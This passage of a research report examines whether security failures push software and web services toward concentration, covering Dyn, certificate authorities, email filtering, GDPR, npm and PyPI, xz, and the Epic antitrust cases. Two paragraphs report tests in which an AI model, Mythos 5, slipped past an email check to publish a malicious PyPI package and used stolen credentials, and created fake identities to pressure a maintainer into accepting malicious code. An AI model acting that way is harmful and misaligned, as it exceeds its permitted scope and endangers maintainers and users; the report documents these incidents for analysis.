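The monthly data also show that customers reacted to the attack by adding a second supplier. For five years, between 91% and 93% of the sites had used a single provider. The share was 92.2% at the start of October 2016, 89.4% a month later and 87.3% the following May. Among the top 100 sites, it fell from 86% to 78% within four months. Prices and features are unlikely to have changed enough in one month to explain the drop, so it is good evidence of a response to a security failure.

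Not every customer reacts this way. Haq (2022), in *Industry, popularity effect if customers leave cloud providers following a DDoS attack*, studied a single event and found that customers' characteristics strongly influence what they do after an outage.

Security may still have favoured large providers when no major attack was under way. Abhishta, van Rijswijk-Deij and Nieuwenhuis describe protection against DDoS attacks as a key selling point of specialist naming firms in *Measuring the Impact of a Successful DDoS Attack on the Customer Behaviour*. Cloudflare, the largest provider in 2020 with about 24% of sites, protected its customers by routing their traffic through its own network. This design did not allow them to register a second provider, and almost none had one.

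Dyn resembles an AI component marketplace only loosely. It was a commercial supplier that did not publish other people's work, and the attackers made it unreachable without planting anything in it, so the case is closer to an outage at a closed AI company than to malware on ClawHub. Hidden dependence is a better parallel. DNSMadeEasy directly served about 1% of sites, but its failure could have affected 25% because DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, relied on it. A package such as LiteLLM also reaches many of its users indirectly, so counting only the components people choose directly would understate concentration.

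### A certificate authority that lost its browsers' trust

The certificate figures contain the clearest case of a security failure that led to consolidation. In 2017, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the three largest authorities, after finding that Symantec had issued some improperly. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert the same year, and by 2020 DigiCert's certificates were on 32% of the top 100,000 sites.

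Customers left Symantec because a browser maker removed their choice, not out of fear. Google did the same with outside extensions in 2014, but in Symantec's case the business went to a rival supplier rather than to the browser maker.

Price also mattered. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, grew from 2.4% of sites to 15% over the same period. Much of the increase in the table came from the rapid spread of encryption. Among encrypted sites only, the top three authorities' combined share rose from roughly 56% to 60%.

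### Email and the advantage of seeing more spam

Email is a closer match to an open marketplace, because anyone can write to anyone and receivers have to filter out the abuse. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) identified who receives mail for three groups of domains: 93,538 that stayed popular throughout the study, 580,537 random .com domains and 3,496 belonging to US government bodies. They compared snapshots from June 2017 to June 2021, starting in June 2018 for the government group.

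Among the popular domains, the top five companies' share rose from 40.1% to 49.0%. Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. The share of domains running their own mail servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, and more than a quarter of the domains that stopped running their own servers moved to Google or Microsoft.

Among the random .com domains, by contrast, the web host GoDaddy led with 29.0%, ahead of Google at 9.4% and Microsoft at 5.8%. Many small sites use the mailbox that comes with their hosting because it is convenient. But the web hosts' share was flat or falling, and Google and Microsoft were gaining in this group too.

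Two of the five largest companies among popular domains, Proofpoint and Mimecast, filter incoming mail for spam and fraud and pass the rest to the customer's own servers. They do not provide mailboxes, so a customer can buy better filtering without changing mailbox provider, although there are few filtering firms. Liu and colleagues link the two firms' growth to continuing worries about security, but they did not test why domains moved. Google and Microsoft also sell mailboxes together with calendars and office software, so the study cannot separate security from convenience as reasons for moving.

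The shift has continued. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, classified about 659,000 popular domains in July 2026 and found that 21.8% used Google for mail and 16.8% used Microsoft. The share running their own mail servers had halved since 2016, from 44.6% to 22.4%. These self-run shares are far above Liu's 11.7% and 7.9%, probably because Berezin identifies providers from the mail server's published name. Liu and colleagues showed that this method often misclassifies hosted mail as self-run, and that it was right only 40% of the time in one difficult sample of 200 .com domains. The direction of Berezin's trend is more reliable than the levels, though his source of popular domains changed in 2022.

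Filtering can favour large email providers, partly because a provider with more mailboxes sees more spam to learn from. According to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, volunteers in the 1990s kept shared lists of abusive senders. Any mail operator could use the lists, and a listed sender could dispute its entry. When criminals began sending spam from large networks of infected computers, filters trained on many customers' mail worked better than the lists. The big providers' advantage grew as they collected more data, which they did not share.

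The second is that strict filters at the big providers make it harder to run a small server. Gamba and colleagues write that small and independent senders face often opaque barriers, and Berezin reports the same problem for new servers. An organisation whose messages keep landing in spam folders has a reason to move to Google or Microsoft even if its incoming mail is clean. Berezin works for an email marketing firm, which has an interest in getting messages delivered.

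*Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities, describes spam and malware filtering as a significant selling point of cloud email. It adds that a university that moves to cloud email also lets the provider decide which messages reach its staff and students.

Of these cases, email best supports the idea that abuse of an open system leads to concentration. Users also benefited, since the large providers now let through much less spam than in the mid-2000s. But Gamba and colleagues say their cases do not settle whether better filtering required the loss of open, shared control. The email protocol stayed open throughout, so the concentration occurred among the companies that handle the mail.

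Large email receivers can also set rules for everyone else. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which specifies how receivers should handle mail that fails a check on its sender. Berezin counted 458,467 domains with such a record in July 2026, but only 46.9% of them had a policy of quarantining or rejecting failing mail. The requirement produced much more formal compliance than protection. Requiring publishers to fill in a security declaration could have the same result in an AI marketplace.

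### Code on websites after the EU's privacy law

Websites load code from outside companies to show adverts, count visitors and play videos. This is the closest of the three services to a component marketplace, because developers add parts that other people wrote and typically use many at once. The pressure came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It made websites responsible for the personal data that these outside companies, or vendors, collected, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

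In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. They calculated the index from each vendor's share of all the links between sites and vendors, as in the example with ten websites.

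| Type of vendor | Index before | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Security | 8,926 | +8.9% | +5.5% |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | +4.9% | +56.5% |

Google was powerful despite the low starting index for all vendors. Its advertising platform reached more than three-quarters of the sites, but it had only 14.5% of the advertising links because most sites used several advertising vendors. When a site that used both Google's platform and a rival dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

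Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites favoured large vendors because they offered better products or better legal compliance. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that it came from website owners' choices rather than visitors' fears. Three-quarters of the cut came within about two days of the deadline, so changes in price or quality are unlikely to explain it.

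This study therefore isolates its cause better than the others, at least in the first week, but that cause was legal risk rather than a security failure. It shows that business customers who suddenly become accountable for their suppliers drop the small ones first. A serious malware attack might have the same effect if customers feared being blamed for it.

The increase in the overall index had disappeared by the end of 2018. Johnson and colleagues offer two main explanations. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed their compliance, and the use of vendors had already been growing for years. Without a clean comparison group, the researchers cannot determine how much each contributed. The increase in concentration lasted longer in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

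In the market for privacy compliance tools, by contrast, sites' use more than doubled in 27 weeks, and the concentration index rose by more than half. This market was tiny at the start, with about one tool for every fifty sites, so a few vendors could change it a great deal. Still, the increase suggests that a new rule can concentrate the market for compliance checking even when the market being checked returns to normal.

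### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts similar legal pressure on security itself, covering software and connected devices sold in the EU. From December 2027, a manufacturer will have to assess its product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of its components and fix flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. Most manufacturers may certify their own products, but some sensitive categories can need an outside assessor. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

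The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The Act does not cover people who publish free software without commercial activity, and hosting packages in an open registry does not by itself make the host a seller. The Act also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards cannot be fined, but they must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development.

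Most of the duty therefore falls on the company that builds free components into a paid product, and it must exercise due diligence on each component. A hobbyist's free MCP server would generally be exempt, but a firm that sold an assistant containing it would be responsible for checking it. The firm could do the checks itself, pay someone else to do them, or use fewer and better-known components, as the websites did in 2018.

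Fines may also affect companies unevenly. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share. They suspect this was because GDPR fines depend on global revenue. The Act's fines also depend on global revenue, so companies that sell little in Europe may be the most cautious about unfamiliar components.

The main figure for the Act's cost is still a forecast. In 2022 the European Commission estimated compliance costs of up to about €29 billion, or roughly 2% of the €1,485 billion in annual sales of the products covered. This average doesn't show the heavier burden on small suppliers relative to their sales, which arises because much of the paperwork costs about the same whatever the sales. The Act gives small firms some relief, including simpler documentation and no fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Less than three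 months of reporting is little evidence of the total cost, because the more expensive duties have not begun.

A study like Johnson's could test the effect on concentration by recording which components commercial products contain before and after December 2027. The data will be harder to collect than in 2018, when anyone could see a website's vendors by loading the page. The Act requires manufacturers to list their components but not to publish the lists.

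## Case histories of npm, PyPI and shared software libraries

Founders and owners usually explain a sale or a new rule in a dated announcement. Popular registries are attacked so often that almost any decision will follow an attack, so timing alone does not show that the attack caused the decision. It helps to know what other pressures the owner faced, and whether a similar project made the same choice after the same kind of attack. npm and PyPI allow such a comparison because both have suffered account thefts and poisoned releases, but Microsoft's GitHub owns npm while a non-profit foundation runs PyPI.

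### How npm changed hands

Isaac Schlueter wrote npm in 2009 and ran its registry on borrowed servers. By the end of 2013 it had about a million active users and serious outages. In Increment's *Interview with Isaac Z. Schlueter, CEO of npm* (2017), he said he then started a company instead of a foundation because npm's costs were growing exponentially. Foundations raise roughly the same sum each year, which suits a project with steady costs. If a foundation raised $5 million a year while costs began at $1 million and doubled annually, it would run short in the fourth year. Asked whether Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in an underfunded encryption library, had influenced him, Schlueter said he had made his decision before it.

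npm's first crisis, which also wasn't an attack, came in March 2016, when the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute over a package name with Kik, a messaging company, and withdrew his packages from the registry. One of them was left-pad, a few lines of code that pad text on its left side, and projects that used it stopped building. npm wrote afterwards that many projects had depended on it directly or indirectly.

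npm responded by limiting publishers' right to withdraw their work, on the ground that ["a single actor can wreak significant havoc"](npm).

 

The new policy, prompted by an outage, gave npm more power over its publishers. As InfoQ (2016) describes it, a publisher could freely remove a version only in its first 24 hours. After that, npm's staff had to agree, and they would refuse if other packages depended on it. If every version of a package was removed, npm would reserve the name with a placeholder so that nobody could publish a malicious package under it.

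In 2018, a volunteer known as right9ctrl offered to help with event-stream, an npm package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, and the maintainer handed it over. The volunteer added a dependency containing malicious code that targeted users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The code was in the published package but not in the public source, and CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* notes that npm did not then require the two to match. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, its security team learned of the malware on 26 November, deleted it and took over the package.

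npm's owners sold the company 16 months later, but money explains the sale better than event-stream does. In 2019 an employees' letter, quoted by Business Insider, blamed management for the loss of 20% of the staff, and GitHub launched a rival package service that May. Packt Hub relayed a report that npm's latest funding would last only until early 2020. In March 2020 GitHub, which Microsoft had bought in 2018, agreed to buy npm. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub acquires npm to strengthen its open-source community presence* (2020) notes that npm had raised at least $8 million and that the parties did not disclose the price.

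Schlueter's reasons in *Next Phase Montage* (blog.izs.me, 2020) were that the registry would survive and have more resources, and that he would have less stress. He did not mention attacks. GitHub (2020) listed reliable infrastructure, better tools and the developer community as its priorities, and put security under longer-term plans. Announcements tend to leave out embarrassing reasons, but the embarrassing one here, a shortage of money, is on record elsewhere. Security may have added to the costs, as Arce's work on small platforms would predict, though neither side gave a figure.

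npm already held 1.3 million packages and served 75 billion downloads a month when GitHub bought it, so the sale gave a dominant registry a richer owner without raising its share. GitHub did not buy the packages themselves, and anyone could still publish for free. But one company now hosted much of the world's source code, sold a service for building it and ran the registry that distributed the resulting packages.

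### The worms of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself). Its operators used a stolen maintainer account to publish a package version that ran a script when installed. When another maintainer installed that version, the script stole their credentials and used them to publish infected versions of more packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known signs of the worm.

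npm had introduced trusted publishing, which replaces stored passwords with short-lived credentials, two months before the worm. GitHub had meant to let people adopt it at their own pace. After Shai-Hulud it announced that publishers would have only three options: publishing from their own computer with two-factor login, using a token that expires within seven days, or trusted publishing. By January 2026 GitHub had revoked the old long-lived tokens, and the maintainer who writes philna.sh (2026) had to rebuild an automated release process as a result. GitHub named the attack and abandoned its own slower plan because of it, so this is the clearest case in npm's history of a security failure causing a change of control. The new rules restrict how people publish, but they do not restrict who may do so.

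GitHub went further in 2026. Its own summary, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, lists several changes:

- If a prominent npm account changes its email address or uses a recovery code, npm blocks it from publishing for 72 hours.
- Maintainers can choose to hold each release until someone approves it with a second login factor.
- Version 12 of the npm program stops running packages' installation scripts unless the user approves them.
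- Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits until a release is at least three days old, except for security fixes.

The three-day wait would have kept out the poisoned LiteLLM releases, which were available for two and a half hours. It does little against malware that goes unnoticed for longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that one group had published since August 2023.

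On 4 August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop got past the tighter rules. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with well over 100 million downloads a week, added malicious code to the project's public source and immediately issued a release. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts more than 430 affected packages. The Russian-language *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, and TechRadar reports more than 1,300 packages. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, so they do not measure how many people received the worm.

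ChainDrop ran from an installation script, which npm's new default would have blocked. It also spread with stolen npm tokens, and even a seven-day token lasts long enough for a worm that can infect hundreds of packages in hours. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September a Shai-Hulud program that researchers had already documented appeared in four more npm releases despite the registry's malware scanning. GitHub scans every version of the more than 30,000 packages published each day, and a person confirms each detection before the company acts. A 1% false-positive rate would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day. Having a wealthy owner has evidently not made npm safe, though nobody can say how it would have fared under a poorer one.

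### How trusted publishing works

A build service runs a project's scripts on its own computers and turns source code into a finished package. Projects used to store a long-lived publishing token there, which is what the worms looked for. Trusted publishing removes the stored token in five steps:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository, build service and release script may publish the package.
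2. When the project makes a release, the build service issues a signed statement that identifies the repository and script.
3. The registry checks the signature and compares the statement with the maintainer's registration.
4. If they match, the registry issues a temporary credential. On PyPI it lasts 15 minutes and works only for the matching projects.
5. The script uploads the package, and the credential soon expires.

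PyPI also checks the permanent ID number of the GitHub account that owns the repository. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that without this check, someone could register an abandoned username and inherit its right to publish.

For public projects, npm automatically attaches provenance, a signed record of the source and build behind a package. Provenance would have made the event-stream attack harder to hide, because the malicious code was missing from the public source. It did not expose ChainDrop, because the attackers had changed the public source itself, so the record was accurate even though the package was malicious. Similarly, LiteLLM's October release came from the company's own pipeline. William Woodruff, an engineer who helped build the scheme for PyPI, warns that the "trust" is between a registry and a build service and does not show users whether a package is safe.

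### Which build services qualify

PyPI launched trusted publishing in 2023 with support for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. It added GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState in 2024 (*Expanding Trusted Publisher Support*). npm accepts GitHub Actions, GitLab and, since April 2026, CircleCI. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026), these three services cover a large majority of npm publishers who use a build service. Private Packagist's *Trusted Publishing for artifact packages* lists only GitHub Actions.

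PyPI says it will support only platforms that a reasonable number of its publishers use, and it rules out home-made ones. The rule guards against careless build services, which could let an attacker publish in the name of any of their customers, but it also excludes competent small operators. Projects at CERN, the European physics laboratory, wanted to publish from the laboratory's own GitLab server, according to a 2024 request by the GitHub user di. PyPI began a trial for such servers in November 2025, with its staff adding each one by hand.

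Participants in *New OIDC providers for Trusted Publishing*, a discussion on the Python forum, disagreed about accepting smaller services. Codeberg, a non-profit code host, did not qualify, partly because its main build system could not issue signed statements. One participant argued that limiting the list of accepted services does little for safety, because customers of an excluded service have to give it a long-lived token, which is more damaging if stolen. Another complained that npm's token rules in effect force publishers onto GitHub.

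That complaint goes too far, since npm also accepts two other build services and lets people publish by hand. But a maintainer with a private build server has to replace a token every week, which GitHub customers don't have to do. GitHub set the token limit, chose the accepted services and sells one of them. New services also need customers before they can qualify, and qualifying would make it easier to attract customers.

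It is unclear whether the rules have moved publishers to large build services. Finding out would require each service's share of npm releases before and after September 2025. PyPI puts less pressure on publishers to move because it still accepts ordinary tokens. PyPI (2025) reports that trusted publishing accounted for over 25% of the files uploaded in October 2025.

### PyPI under a foundation

The Python Software Foundation introduced trusted publishing on PyPI in April 2023, more than two years before npm, whose corporate owner later pressed publishers to use it. Google paid for much of the development of PyPI's version. PyPI has a small staff, so its lead counts against the idea that only a large company can protect a registry.

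PyPI still depends on large companies. Fastly, a content delivery firm, donates the bandwidth, and the Alpha-Omega fund supports security staff. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant to improve Python's security, because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes. In January 2026 Anthropic pledged the foundation $1.5 million over two years, mostly for security. The pledge provides $750,000 a year, about 15% of the foundation's annual budget of roughly $5 million. Schlueter's worry about exponential costs has not come true for PyPI, partly because donors cover the costs that grow fastest.

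AI systems can now attack the registry as well. Anthropic's assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by mistake. An email check delayed the model until it found a free disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then opened an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

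### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Most shared libraries have no company behind them that could be sold. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a programming mistake in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. The survey firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

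Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, whose 18 backers each promised $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $5.4 million. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit, and OpenSSL remained independent. Google released its own version, BoringSSL, the same year, and Amazon published a smaller replacement in 2015. These were steps towards vertical integration by firms that could afford them, though Google had already been maintaining private changes to OpenSSL for years.

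Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a volunteer-run library that Java programs use to keep records of events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and its security arm, OpenSSF, published a two-year plan, costing about $150 million, to make open-source software more secure. Six companies pledged just over $30 million. Google and Microsoft had already started Alpha-Omega, another open-source security project, that February with $5 million. Users kept using Log4j, but not all of them updated it. In 2024 the security firm Sonatype found that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

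Unlike those two mistakes, the xz backdoor of 2024 was a deliberate attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a compression tool in most Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed its tired maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan eventually used that control to add a hidden way into other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took half a second too long and found the backdoor before it had reached most stable systems.

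Later that year GitHub and its partners opened a $1.25 million fund that offered 125 projects $10,000 each. GitHub reported that the first 71 projects had fixed more than 1,100 flaws. The fund was for open-source security generally, so the xz attack was at most one reason for it. Money might not have prevented the attack, since Jia Tan offered free labour. Payment would have helped mainly by giving the maintainer less reason to accept that offer.

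### Limits on outside contributions

Some maintainers have begun to turn away free labour, mostly to save their own time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for bug reports in January 2026. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, but the share of correct reports had fallen from over 15% to under 5%. Stenberg blamed low-quality AI-written submissions for much of the decline. He has also credited AI tools with finding real bugs in curl, so he was objecting to careless reports, not AI itself.

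The same month, the drawing tool tldraw began closing all pull requests, or proposed code changes, from outsiders. Ghostty, a terminal program, limited AI-written pull requests to problems its maintainers had already agreed to fix. In February GitHub gave projects a setting to refuse all outside pull requests. The code remains free to use and copy, but fewer people can change the main version.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent running Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a test of its hacking skills. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. All the unsanctioned activity in AISI's tests happened within four days, whereas Jia Tan's campaign against xz took years.

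AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because AISI had switched off safeguards and allowed internet access, and a faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reproduced the attacks in simulations and found similar results with other companies' models.

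A project closed to strangers would have avoided that pull request. But a member of the public also suspected the code and examined it in an isolated environment, and closed projects get less of that kind of help. AISI recommended basic security measures and care with outside code, and did not ask projects to close.

### Causes and outcomes

The table classifies the cases by the four outcomes.

| Case | Main trigger | Outcome |
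|---|---|---|
| npm becomes a company, 2014 | Growth and outages | None of the four |
| left-pad rule, 2016 | Outage after a naming dispute | Gatekeeping |
| event-stream, 2018 | Attack | Gatekeeping of one package |
| Sale of npm, 2020 | Shortage of money | Same gatekeeping under a larger owner |
| npm publishing rules, 2025–26 | Shai-Hulud | Gatekeeping; effect on build services unmeasured |
| PyPI's defences, 2023–26 | Stolen credentials and account takeovers | Gatekeeping and shared safeguards |
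| Heartbleed, 2014 | Programming mistake | Shared safeguards; some vertical integration |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Programming mistake | Shared safeguards |
| xz, 2024 | Attack | Shared safeguards, loosely linked |
| Limits on contributions, 2025–26 | Reviewers' workload | Gatekeeping by individual projects |

The comparison between npm and PyPI suggests that attacks led to tighter rules under both kinds of owner, while finances determined who the owner was. Two registries are a small sample, and they share some donors and advisers. The libraries are also unrepresentative, because they became famous for how much software relied on them, which made them hard to abandon. Users may have dropped lesser-known packages after an attack without anyone recording it.

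None of the cases shows market concentration, but nobody seems to have checked whether downloads shifted toward large publishers within a registry. Worried developers could stay on npm and switch to packages that large companies maintain, and the registry's total downloads would not change. npm publishes download counts for each package, so a researcher could calculate the largest publishers' share before and after September 2025.

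## What courts and regulators found about the security argument

The reasons platform owners gave in earlier cases came mostly from their own announcements. An antitrust lawsuit lets an opponent demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Epic Games sued both Apple and Google in August 2020, after each had removed Fortnite from its store for taking payments outside the store's billing system. Both companies said their restrictions protected users. A judge ruled for Apple on most points, and a jury found against Google.

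### How the law weighs a security claim

American courts judge most restrictions of this kind by a test called the rule of reason. In the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc*, the 2023 appeal ruling in the Apple case, the judges described four steps:

1. The challenger shows that the restriction harms competition, for example by keeping prices high.
2. The owner shows a genuine benefit, such as security that customers want.
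3. The challenger shows that a substantially less restrictive measure would work virtually as well, without costing significantly more.
4. If the challenger fails at step 3, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

A real security benefit can therefore justify a restriction unless a milder one would work nearly as well. The owner does not have to choose the mildest measure, and the challenger has to prove that the alternative would work. An owner can win because the challenger described the alternative badly, so a ruling in the owner's favour does not show that the restriction was necessary. Few cases get far enough to test a security claim. One brief to the court reported that judges had decided 90% of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 at the first step.

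### App review on trial

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the Apple case without a jury over 16 days in May 2021. Her *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) is the most detailed judicial examination of a closed store's security.

The iPhone has four defences against malware. Apple scans software for known threats, requires a signature that traces code to a registered developer, confines each app to its own area of the system (a "sandbox"), and reviews apps before listing them. The first three do not depend on which store an app comes from. James Mickens, the computer scientist who testified for Epic, argued that Apple could therefore allow distribution outside its own store and keep the protections that mattered.

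The judge thought this overlooked users who grant permissions by mistake. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave the example of malware that poses as a dating app, asks for access to the user's photos and then encrypts them for ransom. The sandbox cannot stop this, because the user has agreed to the access. A human reviewer can check whether an app matches its description and notice, for example, that a tic-tac-toe game has no reason to ask for health data. This was Apple's strongest argument, and Epic had no good answer to it. Mickens himself called a system with unrestricted sideloading "absolute mayhem".

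There was less evidence about how well the review worked. Apple's former head of app review put its error rate at around 15% in 2015, but the trial produced little evidence of how many of those errors admitted bad apps and how many rejected good ones. The judge also could not tell whether one reviewer does better than several. Mickens said more stores would put more people on the problem, while Apple's expert, Aviel Rubin, said splitting the work would leave each store knowing less. The judge found both effects plausible but had no evidence of their relative size.

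She also relied on a Nokia report that blamed rival stores for Android's higher malware rates. However, the 2020 Android study suggests that the risk varies among rival stores, since some came close to Google Play's low rate of flagged files.

Zittrain predicted that frightened users would choose locked-down devices. In Apple's internal surveys, 50% to 62% of users in most countries called security and privacy an important part of their decision to buy an iPhone. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, uses an iPhone and testified that he found Apple's approach to privacy and data security better than Google's. This evidence supports the prediction better than what Zittrain offered in 2008. But security and privacy may not have been the deciding reason for these buyers, and buyers can want a secure phone without wanting Apple to forbid other app stores.

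The judge also found that a trusted store helps small and new developers, because users will download an unfamiliar app without worrying about it. If she was right, strict gatekeeping can reduce market concentration by spreading installs across more publishers. Her finding rested on testimony and economic reasoning, not on a measurement of who gained installs.

### The comparison with the Mac

Epic's best counter-example was Apple's own Mac, where users can install programs from anywhere. Developers can submit programs to Apple for notarisation, which on the Mac is an automatic malware scan, and programs that have not passed it carry a warning.

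Federighi testified that the Mac had a malware problem compared with the iPhone, and that 110 instances of malware had got through in 2020 despite notarisation. The District Court gave this little weight, and the judge suspected him of "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument". Apple had always described the Mac as safe, and Federighi had said before the trial that he had no data comparing the two devices. Apple collected malware data from Macs but not from iPhones, so there was no iPhone figure to compare with the 110.

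Epic also produced documents from the iPhone's early development showing that Apple had considered signing apps for security while letting developers distribute them freely. One document called the method of distribution a "policy decision". Apple therefore knew from the start that it could check apps without being their only distributor. The judge concluded that alternatives offering the same security were "readily achievable".

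Epic nevertheless lost on this point. The Mac system had no human review, which the judge considered the most valuable part of Apple's process. Apple's executives said human review would not scale to that system, although Apple already reviewed every app in its own store. Epic had also asked for an order that seemed to largely end app review, and it left unclear how Apple could charge for its technology. The judge declined to overrule Apple "on an underdeveloped record".

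### Where the 30% came from

The security argument explained Apple's commission much less well. Apple took 30% of app sales and in-app purchases, a rate it had chosen without analysing what the store cost to run. Eddy Cue, who set the rate with Steve Jobs, said they had compared it with the 40% to 50% cost of distributing boxed software.

Epic's financial expert calculated that the App Store's operating margin exceeded 75% in 2018 and 2019. Apple disputed his method, but its own internal calculations produced similar figures. On a $10 purchase, Apple would receive $3 and spend less than 75 cents of it running the store. App review is only one of those costs, so keeping users safe cannot account for most of the $3.

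Apple also defended the commission as payment for its technology, on which it spent heavily. The judge agreed that Apple deserved some compensation but found that this explanation of the 30% rate was a pretext. In late 2020 Apple halved the rate for developers earning under $1 million. Tim Cook, its chief executive, admitted that lawsuits had been "in the back of [his] head".

Apple made a separate security claim for its payment system, which it said could verify that buyers had received their digital goods. Testimony showed that Apple simply asked the developer to confirm delivery. The judge also found that Apple broke California law by forbidding developers to tell customers about other ways to pay, and she ordered it to stop.

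### The appeal and the contempt finding

The Ninth Circuit upheld most of the district court's ruling in Epic v. Apple in April 2023. It accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple's closed App Store, since people who valued security could buy an iPhone and people who preferred lower prices could buy an Android phone. It also agreed that a Mac-style scan without human review would not protect users as well.

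The judges then considered a system in which Apple would fully review every app and return it to the developer to distribute anywhere. They wrote that this would "clearly" be virtually as effective for security as the closed store. Epic still lost, because it had not explained how Apple would collect payment under that system.

Apple still checks every app in the EU's rival iPhone stores and collects its own fees. This shows that Apple can charge for apps distributed through other stores, but it doesn't settle what fee would be fair.

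In the later dispute, over payments, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found in April 2025 that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her order. Apple had allowed links to developers' own websites but charged up to 27% on the resulting sales and showed users a full-screen warning. An employee working on the wording had written that "external website" sounded scary, "so execs will love it". This is the clearest evidence in either case of a company using the language of safety to protect revenue, though it concerns links to websites, not malware in apps. The judge also found that a finance executive had lied under oath about when Apple settled on the fee.

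An appeals court upheld the contempt finding later that year. Apple (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to review the standard for contempt and how far the order applies beyond Epic. The court agreed on 30 June to hear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*) and limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). Argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027 (US Supreme Court, 2026, *October Term 2026*). In its petition, Apple did not ask the justices to revisit security, so the 2023 findings on app review will probably stand whatever they decide.

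### Epic v. Google

Android has always allowed sideloading and other stores, so Google could not defend a closed platform. Before its own trial, Apple (2021) argued that Google was tightening its screening and moving towards Apple's model. Epic's case against Google concerned the deals that kept rival stores weak. Google shared revenue with phone makers that favoured its store and paid large game developers to stay on Google Play. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026), Google discouraged phone makers from preloading or promoting other stores and tried to hide it.

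In December 2023 the jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. Jurors do not write reasons, so nobody can tell how they weighed Google's evidence on safety. Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages, and Judge James Donato told the jury that it could assume the missing messages were unfavourable to Google.

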